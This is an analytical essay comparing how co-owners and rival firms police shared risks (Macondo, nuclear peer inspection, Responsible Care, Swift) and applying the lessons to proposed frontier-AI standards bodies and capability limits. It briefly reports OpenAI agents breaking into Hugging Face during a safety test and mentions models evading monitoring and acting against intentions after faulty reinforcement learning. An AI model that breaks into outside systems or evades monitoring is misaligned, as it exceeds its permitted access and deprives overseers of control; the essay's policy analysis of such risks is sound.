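The partners had tighter control over spending. BP needed their approval for any job costing $500,000 or more, except in an emergency, and had to ask again if a well was going to run more than 10 percent over budget.

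### What Anadarko and MOEX could see and stop

The two partners were entitled to a lot of information about the well but had much less power to act on it. On working days, BP had to send them reports on the previous day's drilling, including any difficulties and details of the cement and steel casing. A partner that paid for access could also follow the rig's measurements live.

| What a non-operator could do | What limited it |
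|---|---|
| Inspect the rig | It had to give 48 hours' notice where possible and not interfere unreasonably with the work |
| Refuse to pay for a cost overrun | BP could approve the overrun alone, and the partner that refused would give up some future oil or part of the lease |
| Oppose a proposal that needed a vote | BP needed only one partner's support, so both had to refuse |
| Vote to remove BP as operator | It needed a listed cause, such as a final ruling of gross negligence or a serious breach that BP had failed to correct, and removal took at least 90 days |

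None of these rights let a partner order BP to stop work. The contract let BP refuse any job it reasonably believed to be unsafe, but gave no similar weight to a partner's judgment about danger.

The spending controls had another weakness. They applied when BP wanted to spend more, whereas the dangerous choices at Macondo saved money, so a partner that watched only for overruns would not notice them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) put the avoided costs at $13.5 million. BP saved about $1.5 million by not running a test of the cement, and about $10 million by using a material meant for plugging leaks in the rock as a spacer between fluids in the well. It would have spent the remaining $2 million on repairing the cement if the people on the rig had read a pressure test correctly.

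On a shared AI campus, an operator that cancelled a security audit would likewise come in under budget, so the other owners would need a right to approve the cancellation itself.

### The blowout

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, was preparing to seal the Macondo well temporarily and leave. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to keep out oil and gas. That afternoon the crew lowered the pressure in the well to test for leaks. The results clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew agreed on a mistaken explanation and carried on.

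Gas reached the rig that night and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. About 3.19 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf before engineers capped the well on 15 July. The investigators traced all the technical failures to management errors by BP and its contractors. For instance, BP kept changing its plans until the last minute, which sometimes confused the people on the rig.

An attentive partner probably could not have prevented the explosion that day. A daily report on the pressure test would probably have arrived too late. The rig's data showed something wrong from 9:01 p.m., in the last hour before the blowout, but the specialists monitoring the data missed or misunderstood the signs. Anadarko or MOEX would have had a better chance in the preceding days, while BP was revising its plans, but they would still have had to persuade BP. Sending reports on the rig's operations to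 more people might not have helped much either, since about 80 BP employees and contractors already received them.

The rulings don't establish how closely Anadarko was watching. The judge kept evidence of what Anadarko knew out of the first trial because he considered it irrelevant. He had already decided in 2011 that any information Anadarko had "did not give rise to a duty to intercede" in BP's work.

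### The partners' dispute and the penalty

The owners soon argued over who should pay. On 18 June 2010, with oil still flowing, Anadarko's chief executive distanced his company from BP and pointed to BP's responsibilities to its co-owners under the operating agreement, according to Petroleum News' *Possible Anadarko liability for some spill costs causes concern*. By the time that article appeared, BP had spent more than $3 billion on the response and committed another $20 billion to a fund. Anadarko might have to pay a quarter.

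Anadarko had little hope of avoiding the government's claims. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, companies that lease an area of seabed are strictly liable for a spill from a well there, so they must pay even if they did nothing wrong. *Order and Reasons* (2012), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, confirmed that this covered both BP and Anadarko, and traced the law to the idea that those who profit most from oil should bear the most risk. The liability was also joint, so the government could demand the full cost of the cleanup from either company. BP paid the Coast Guard's invoices promptly and asked its partners for their shares.

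Anadarko refused, arguing that BP had been grossly negligent and that the contract therefore excused Anadarko from paying. BP wanted arbitrators to decide. By the time the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana considered that request, MOEX had settled with BP. Anadarko settled too, in October 2011, for $4 billion. In return, BP dropped its claims and agreed to cover any further compensation that Anadarko might owe to victims, but not penalties.

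Anadarko may have settled too early. According to EPA, the US environmental regulator, the court found BP grossly negligent in September 2014, almost three years after the settlement. The following February, the judge set BP's maximum fine at $4,300 a barrel, the rate for gross negligence (Bronstad, 2015, *US judge rules that BP should face maximum civil penalty*). If Anadarko had held out, it might have avoided paying most of the $4 billion, but arbitrators could have read the contract differently, and it would have spent those years without BP's protection against other claims. A clause that excuses partners when the operator is grossly negligent is of limited use if it takes more than four years to establish gross negligence.

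Anadarko still faced a civil penalty under the Clean Water Act, which applies to any owner or operator of a facility that spills oil. Because Anadarko was not at fault, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion. The government asked for well over $1 billion, and Anadarko asked for a token amount. In November 2015 Judge Carl Barbier set the penalty at $50 a barrel, which came to $159.5 million, or 4.5 percent of the maximum.

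Barbier gave more weight to Anadarko's lack of fault than to the seriousness of the spill, because he saw the penalty mainly as a way to punish and deter. But he thought a token penalty would be too low, because Anadarko's co-owner and that company's contractors had caused the spill in a business from which Anadarko expected to profit. MOEX, which was just as passive as Anadarko, had settled with the government in 2012 for $90 million, including $20 million of environmental projects. Relative to the companies' stakes, that was more than Anadarko's penalty.

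### Whether liability gave the owners a reason to watch

Anadarko had a strong financial reason to care about BP's work. It paid about $4.16 billion in settlement and penalty, more than 100 times the $38.5 million it had contributed to drilling the well to full depth. Its share of the costs that BP's choices avoided was only about $3.4 million. On those figures, the choices carried an expected loss for Anadarko if they raised the chance of such a disaster by more than about 1 in 1,200.

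The 1990 law's threat of a huge bill was already 20 years old when Macondo blew out, but it evidently did not lead the partners to insist on a contract that let them stop dangerous work. They may have thought a blowout was too unlikely to worry about, or trusted BP, the largest oil and gas producer in the Gulf, to know its business better than they did. Joint liability may also have given them more reason to choose a rich operator, which could pay the cleanup bills, than a careful one.

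Negligence law gave Anadarko and MOEX a reason not to involve themselves in BP's operations. The court dismissed the negligence claims against both companies because neither had operational control, as the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual explains. A partner that had started giving BP instructions might have lost that defence. An owner in this position has to pay for a spill whether or not it monitors the operator, and it may also be found negligent if it interferes. It can reasonably decide to choose its operator carefully and then not intervene.

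Barbier saw at least one possible benefit in the penalty, which he said "might encourage non-operators to avoid investing with careless operators" (Carrier Management, 2015). He also recognised that a high penalty could discourage companies from investing as non-operators at all. Both effects are plausible, but he cited no evidence about how oil companies pick their partners.

Anadarko had argued that penalising non-operators would make drilling less safe by pushing them to get more involved. The argument has some merit, since confusion about plans was already a problem at Macondo, and a second company issuing orders could have made it worse. But it is a much weaker objection to letting partners audit the operator or demand a pause until an outside expert has checked a test result, because they can do both without trying to run the rig.

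Macondo is only one notorious well. If partners elsewhere have talked operators out of risky plans, those conversations probably never became public. The case shows that liability can fail to make owners supervise an operator even when the sums are enormous, but not how often it fails. For a compute venture, it suggests that a law making every owner pay for an accident would work better if the contract also specifically required the non-operating owners to inspect and courts did not treat inspection as taking control.

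### Emergency equipment that rivals own together

After the accident, competing oil companies cooperated on containing blowouts, but not on preventing them. In 2010 they founded the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), an independent, not-for-profit company in Houston that keeps equipment ready to cap a deepwater well. By April 2011 it had ten members, including BP and Anadarko as well as ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell, according to Maritime Professional's *MWCC Membership Grows* (2011). Together the ten had operated about 70 percent of the deepwater wells drilled in the US Gulf from 2007 to 2009.

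Other companies formed similar groups. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists 13 mostly smaller firms in a second Gulf group, now called HWCG, and nine large firms in a third that covers the rest of the world. Each HWCG member has helped pay for the group's equipment and signed a mutual aid agreement to share people and assets in an emergency. Once a year, a member practises its response to a simulated blowout with help from the others, and the offshore safety regulator and the Coast Guard attend.

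MWCC has lasted. AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*, a more recent but undated report, describes further investment in its equipment and reports that its nine members still account for roughly 70 percent of deepwater drilling in the US Gulf. The need for it has also continued, since BP, Shell, Chevron and Anadarko all had deepwater operations in February 2026, according to the *Deepwater Activity Weekly Report* (2026) from BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator.

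The Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) has probably survived mainly because its members need it to do business. After Macondo, US regulators made access to containment equipment a condition of a deepwater drilling permit. A company that left MWCC would have to join another group or buy equipment it might never use. Companies have no similar incentive to supervise a partner's well. Regulators did not require Anadarko to inspect BP's work, and if Anadarko had paid for inspectors, BP and MOEX would have shared the benefit without paying.

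Sharing equipment also avoids most of the friction between rivals. Members can keep a cap and a pair of ships ready without reading one another's drilling plans, inspecting one another's sites as nuclear operators do, or telling a competitor that its engineers are wrong. A regulator can check that the equipment exists and watch a practice exercise, but would find it much harder to tell whether a partner has been paying attention. Since each company runs its own wells, lending a rival a cap after a blowout doesn't make the lender responsible for what caused it.

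AI developers could probably sustain a shared body like the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), such as a team that investigates break-ins at data centres. They would be more likely to remain members if a regulator or an insurer required it, as regulators did in the Gulf. But the team would be worth less to them than MWCC is to oil companies, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights after a theft, whereas engineers eventually stopped the oil at Macondo by capping the well.

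## Nuclear and chemical industry safety bodies, and the one AI developers plan

America's nuclear plant operators send engineers into one another's plants, grade what they find and show the grades to a meeting of chief executives. The oil companies avoided this kind of peer review. Chemical makers also have a common safety programme, but for more than a decade they mostly graded themselves. Neither arrangement requires the companies to own anything together. If competitors can hold one another to rules this way, AI developers may not need a compute venture to do it.

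### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

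INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spends about two weeks on site. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview managers, and compare what they learn with INPO's standards. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and presents them to the utility's chief executive, and the utility must reply with a plan to fix the problems. The next team checks whether the plant has carried it out.

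INPO also grades plants from 1, the best, to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives every utility's grades by name. Executives with good grades enjoyed the meeting, while those with bad grades had to sit among their peers as everyone looked at the list. The public does not see the grades, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more open with inspectors, but it also prevents a plant's neighbours from adding pressure.

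Poor grades also cost operators money. US nuclear operators insure their plants against damage and long outages through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Operators also share liability to the public. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law requires the owners of every other reactor to contribute, currently up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

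Anadarko faced a far larger bill for Macondo and still left the drilling to BP. Unlike Anadarko, nuclear utilities could rely on inspectors whom INPO already employed and every plant let in, so they didn't have to give orders at each other's plants.

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can do both, and its staff can read INPO's evaluations. Rees argued that peer pressure works partly because the executives know the NRC may step in if it fails. The NRC also requires plants to carry property insurance. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a utility that resigned would lose its NEIL coverage and might struggle to keep its plant open.

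It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners wanted fewer shutdowns anyway because an idle reactor earns nothing. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

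### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, was INPO's hardest case in the 1980s. INPO's teams repeatedly criticised the plant, but its operator, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the underlying problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March it ordered the company to shut the plant down, and it later fined the company $1.25 million.

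INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric's chairman a letter that blamed senior management for the plant's problems and judged the company's recovery plans inadequate. The company's president and chairman left within months. New managers took over, and the NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in 1989.

Rees treats the episode as proof that INPO can bring down executives who ignore it. That seems right, but by the time the letter arrived, Philadelphia Electric had been paying for replacement power for nine months and needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors. INPO's earlier criticism had achieved much less, and the letter might have too if the reactors had still been running. INPO was best at diagnosing the problem, but the regulator's order was needed to make the company listen.

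Peach Bottom also had several owners. Philadelphia Electric and Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, each held about 42 percent, and two smaller utilities held the rest. The co-owners evidently did not get the operator to change before the shutdown. Afterwards they sued it over the cost of the outage and settled for about $130 million. Macondo also had an owner with a large stake and no operating role that ended up arguing about money after the event.

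### Whether the utilities were really competitors

When the utilities founded INPO, they barely competed. Most had a monopoly in their own region, and state regulators set electricity prices to cover reasonable costs. A utility could often charge its customers for a safety improvement, and it lost no sales if another utility's plant was better run. Yet an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which is why Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's early years are therefore poor evidence about rivals who would gain from one another's delays.

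The following decades are a better test. Several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. INPO continued its inspections throughout. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after these sales, using reactors that stayed under price regulation as a control group. She found that the sold reactors generated more electricity and their safety record improved.

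So nuclear companies kept their common inspections after they began competing, at least with the NRC and NEIL still in place. But these companies have few secrets to protect from one another. They sell identical electricity, and an engineer who spends two weeks in another company's plant learns little that would win customers. On a similar visit, an AI developer's engineer might learn how a competitor trains its next model. AI developers would probably have to staff their inspections with outsiders, and would lose some of the expertise that INPO gets by borrowing people.

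### Responsible Care, a programme without inspectors

Chemical companies compete for the same customers and guard their processes closely. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to a set of principles and six codes of practice, which included preventing pollution, handling dangerous processes and planning with nearby towns for emergencies.

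Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but it did not use that power to enforce them in the programme's early years. A company could also leave the programme by giving up its membership, but it would then lose the association's lobbying and the right to use the Responsible Care name.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership affected pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

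The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than the rest. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required, because nobody punished them for failing to.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used more data and reached a more negative result. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They also tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join, since the programme could look bad if firms with worsening plants were more likely to do so. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Average pollution across all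 the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The factories reported these emissions themselves, so members may have looked worse partly because they measured more carefully. The size of the effect also depends on whether the analysis properly corrected for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. But neither study found any sign that the programme reduced pollution.

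The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that membership reduced the chance of an accident by about 69 percent, or three accidents per hundred plants each year. The two results are compatible because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas people downwind bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Toshiba and SanDisk's shared rules also worked best where a breach hurt the partners.

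In the early 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems under Responsible Care. A company that failed to obtain a certificate could lose its membership. The auditors check whether a company has procedures and follows them, but they do not set limits on its emissions.

The evidence since then is much less clear. Many of the safety and emissions figures that the council publishes for its members have improved, but so have those of American industry generally. A fair test would compare certified companies with similar ones outside the programme, and would have to separate the effect of the auditors from that of tighter government rules on chemical plants. The older studies don't show whether certification works, because they cover the years before it.

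INPO's better record probably owes a lot to its inspectors, its insurer and the NRC, but INPO also had only a few dozen members running one kind of plant, while Responsible Care covered thousands of facilities making many different products. AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely, like the chemical companies.

### Three proposals for an AI regulator

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of the most capable models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Each plan proposed a body modelled on an existing one. The last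 column of the table follows from how the proposed bodies would work.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who can punish | Whether a developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic): like the US aviation regulator | Outside testers, under a federal agency | The agency, which could block a model's release from the first day | Not while it releases models covered by the law |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind): like FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms | An industry-funded standards body with federal oversight | Nobody at first; later, failing a review could keep a model off the US market | Yes, until reviews become compulsory |
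| Sam Altman (OpenAI): like the International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | The forum's members, by withholding access to frontier models and markets | Yes, but it would lose that access |

Altman's plan most resembles a compute venture, since it offers access to something valuable in return for compliance. It would work poorly against a developer that already had its own frontier model and enough customers at home. Amodei's agency would have the strongest powers, but it needs a law that Congress has not passed.

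Hassabis's version received the most attention in Washington. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought this design reasonable but worried about who would pay. They compared the body with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

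INPO's members fund it too, yet it gives some of them humiliatingly low grades. They have good reason to want accurate grades because they insure one another. AI developers don't insure one another, so the nuclear example weakens Nguyen and colleagues' case less than it might seem to.

They also pointed out that developers currently decide what outside testers may see for each release. They would cover both money and access in one multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that a developer uses only internally. Since models keep changing, they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one date. Responsible Care's auditors also certify processes, which is a reason to keep testing the models too.

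### The standards body that three developers plan

The developers first hoped for a body with federal backing. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled for lack of support within the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, 李 says it stalled because of public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

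On 9 September, Lehane (2026), who runs global policy at OpenAI, committed the company to building voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He argued that such standards should complement compulsory federal rules. A week later, he confirmed that OpenAI had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and said it saw no need for an exemption from competition law, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

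The three companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a developer deploys a model
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting auditors

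Whether the Authority would test models itself is not settled. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that the Center has the resources for the job. If the Authority leaves testing to others, it would influence inspection mainly by deciding which auditors qualify. That could still matter, because a developer choosing its own auditor from a strict list has less room to pick a lenient one.

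Stan notes that the developers modelled the Authority on FINRA but have not set out its enforcement powers, including how it would punish a member. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is serious because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong. FINRA also answers to a federal regulator, the SEC. An Authority without compulsory membership or oversight by a regulator would be more like early Responsible Care.

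The terms for joining and leaving are also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations is not expected to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download, though the standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that three large companies will write standards that smaller competitors cannot meet. A strict standard could burden the members while Meta was outside it, then burden small developers more than large ones once it covered everyone.

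The nuclear example suggests that developers could find it hard to leave the Authority if an insurer, a big customer or a supplier of computing capacity refused to deal with non-members, as NEIL does. SpaceX, for instance, could require developers that rent its computing capacity to be members. Lehane's post also mentions state laws in California, New York and Illinois that OpenAI has supported, and he hopes that states will converge on a common set of safeguards. A state that accepted the Authority's audits as evidence of compliance would give developers a reason to stay, though it might also let the industry set the standards it is judged by.

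AI developers have already had something like a Three Mile Island accident. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The incident increased the pressure for common standards, and it shows why the companies have some interest in one another's conduct. That interest is limited, because a scandal at one developer may bring regulation for all of them but may also send its customers to the others.

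### The pledge at the White House

At the end of September the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. It also covers Meta and SpaceX's xAI, which are not in the group planning the standards body. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

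The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team at each company is to make sure these controls work, outside auditors are to check them, and an independent board-level committee is to review progress reports, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

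On paper, the AI developers' plan goes further than the chemical industry's did in 1988, because it includes outside auditors from the start. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no requirement to publish the auditors' reports, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors. A developer could hire a friendly auditor and keep any bad report private. INPO also keeps its reports private, but the other utilities' chief executives see the grades and the NRC can read the evaluations.

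There is no stated penalty for breaking the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of the models, which is different from checking whether a developer kept its promises. Nothing in the reports suggests that a company would need permission to withdraw. A company that withdrew would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure would matter to companies that need federal contracts and export licences, but how much depends on who is president.

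Zuckerberg described the pledge as a start. It does not specify which auditors are acceptable or what they must examine. The standards body could do so if it launches, but the signatories would first have to agree to let it. The leaders of Meta and Nvidia, two of the companies whose consent would matter most, opposed the government's earlier plan.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

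Under the proposals of late November, developers would go further and agree when to stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

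To calculate pretraining loss, researchers give a model a text and record the probability p that it assigned to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that actually came next. For a text of N words, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N words.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely words. A lower loss or perplexity usually means a more capable model.

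OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this and quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, so a cap on computing power gradually stops restraining them. The rule on North and South's imaginary campus has this weakness because it requires tests only for training runs above an agreed size.

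Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

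Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. His third is that limiting the first stage of training would push developers to do more of the second stage, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

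These objections are persuasive against using loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan himself says Pachocki's limits would rest on loss "and other measurements". But the additional measures Kaplan suggests are harder to standardise than loss. Two developers could agree on a text and compare their losses on it to several decimal places, but they might argue for months about how much AI had accelerated their research.

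In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt the limits individually and measure its own models, and nobody else could punish it for exceeding a limit or abandoning the commitment. A standards body with access to the models could take over the measuring. The owner of a shared data centre would be less able to do this, because it can count the chips a developer uses but can't work out a model's loss from that count.

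## SWIFT and security rules in a network owned by banks

Competing banks adopted common rules about ten years ago for infrastructure they own together, while AI developers are still discussing theirs. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (Swift) carries the messages behind most international payments. After thieves used it to rob Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, Swift made security controls compulsory for every institution on the network. The controls are still in force and have become stricter, so Swift is the most encouraging example so far of a shared safety rule.

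### Owners, board seats and overseers

Banks use Swift to send each other payment instructions, but Swift does not hold money. When a company in Brazil pays a supplier in Japan, the banks involved exchange messages over Swift, then move the money through accounts they keep with each other. About 11,800 institutions in more than 200 countries used the network in 2023 and sent 11.9 billion messages, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024).

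Banks founded Swift in Belgium in 1973 as a cooperative, a company that its customers own. Under the by-laws published by Swift (2024), a bank holds shares in proportion to the fees it pays for using the network. The board reallocates the shares at least every three years, so a bank that uses the network more comes to own more of the company. Otherwise shares can change hands only through a merger, takeover or similar deal, and the new holder must meet Swift's admission rules. With these limits, a dispute like the one over Toshiba's stake in its chip factories is unlikely.

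Swift had 2,335 shareholders in 2023, about a fifth of its users. The other users own no shares but must follow the same security controls, because the controls apply to everyone who connects to the network.

Until 2026, Swift's board had up to 25 directors, all employees of shareholders. According to Swift's governance page, the six countries whose banks held the most shares could propose two directors each, the next ten could propose one each, and the rest shared three seats. Swift's 2015 reallocation gave two seats each to Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US. China and Russia had one each, and Bangladesh had none of its own. A single bank therefore had little chance of blocking a rule it disliked, whereas either owner of North and South's imaginary campus could block one.

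The central banks of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries, have overseen Swift under a formal arrangement since 1997. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight, and the European Central Bank takes part. They review how Swift manages risk, protects information, keeps the network running, plans its technology and communicates with users. Swift is not a bank, so for decades the overseers relied on what Goret, de Guzman and their colleagues at the National Bank of Belgium call "moral suasion". Swift had good reason to listen, since several of the overseers also supervise the banks that own it.

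### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

The thieves got into Bangladesh Bank's computers with deceptive emails, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, published by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, describes four computers and four servers that were connected to both Swift and the open internet, with no firewall and no monitoring.

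The thieves used a program that recorded keystrokes to get the passwords. On 4 February 2016 they sent nearly three dozen orders, for transfers worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its foreign reserves. Researchers at the defence company BAE told Reuters that the thieves also tampered with Swift's software on the Bangladeshi central bank's computers to hide what they had done (Fortune, 2016).

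Five of the orders got through. Sri Lanka returned $20 million, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where the banks apparently lost track of it. According to Fortune (2016), an internal Bangladesh Bank document described "a major lapse" by the New York Fed, and the bank looked into suing. The New York Fed answered that Swift's system had "fully authenticated" the orders.

One bank's poor security endangered the others partly because a bank that receives a Swift message can check that it came from the right institution's system, but not who entered it. Any bank that held money for a badly protected user could receive a convincing false order, pay it, and face a lawsuit. If banks stopped trusting authenticated messages, they would have to confirm large payments some other way, and the network would lose much of its value to all of them.

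Still, the stolen money belonged to Bangladesh Bank, whose own security was weak. A rule against this kind of theft resembles a rule protecting model weights, because the firm that ignores either rule is likely to suffer most.

Swift first treated the theft as the bank's own problem. In March 2016 it attributed the attack to "an internal operational issue" at Bangladesh Bank and encouraged customers to review their security, according to Fortune (2016). In April it issued a software update to help customers spot tampered records. But the Department of Justice alleged in 2018 that the North Korean group that robbed Bangladesh Bank had also broken into several other banks since 2015 and had tried to steal at least $1 billion in all.

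Swift did not wait for a court to decide who was at fault. In November 2026, Bangladeshi investigators' report on the theft was still being postponed, for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

### What the Customer Security Programme requires

Swift responded with the Customer Security Programme, a set of controls for the computers and networks that each user connects to Swift. Users must, for example, keep those machines separate from their office network and protect logins with more than a password. BDO, a consultancy that sells assessments under the programme, counts 25 mandatory controls in the 2024 version and 7 advisory ones, which Swift recommends as good practice.

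Swift revises its list of security controls every year with advice from its overseers and from shareholder groups in each country. In the 2024 version, it made mandatory a previously advisory control on critical work that banks outsource, for instance to cloud providers. Swift published that version in mid-2023 and gave users until the end of 2024 to attest to it. The 2026 version changes the control on data passing between a bank's Swift machines and its back office, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*.

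Swift revises its security rules every year, which avoids the problem of a veto keeping an outdated standard in place. It gives banks early notice of rules that may become compulsory, but it doesn't need each bank's consent. The annual changes create work. Deloitte, which sells help with the programme, finds that even users who complied the year before often have new gaps in compliance.

Each user must attest to its compliance between July and December every year, and a new user must do so before it goes live, according to Swift's *Attest to increase community transparency*. At first banks could assess themselves. Since mid-2021 Swift has required an independent assessment, either by an outside firm or by bank staff who are independent of the team being checked, such as internal auditors. About half of the assessed users choose an outside firm, and about half use their own staff.

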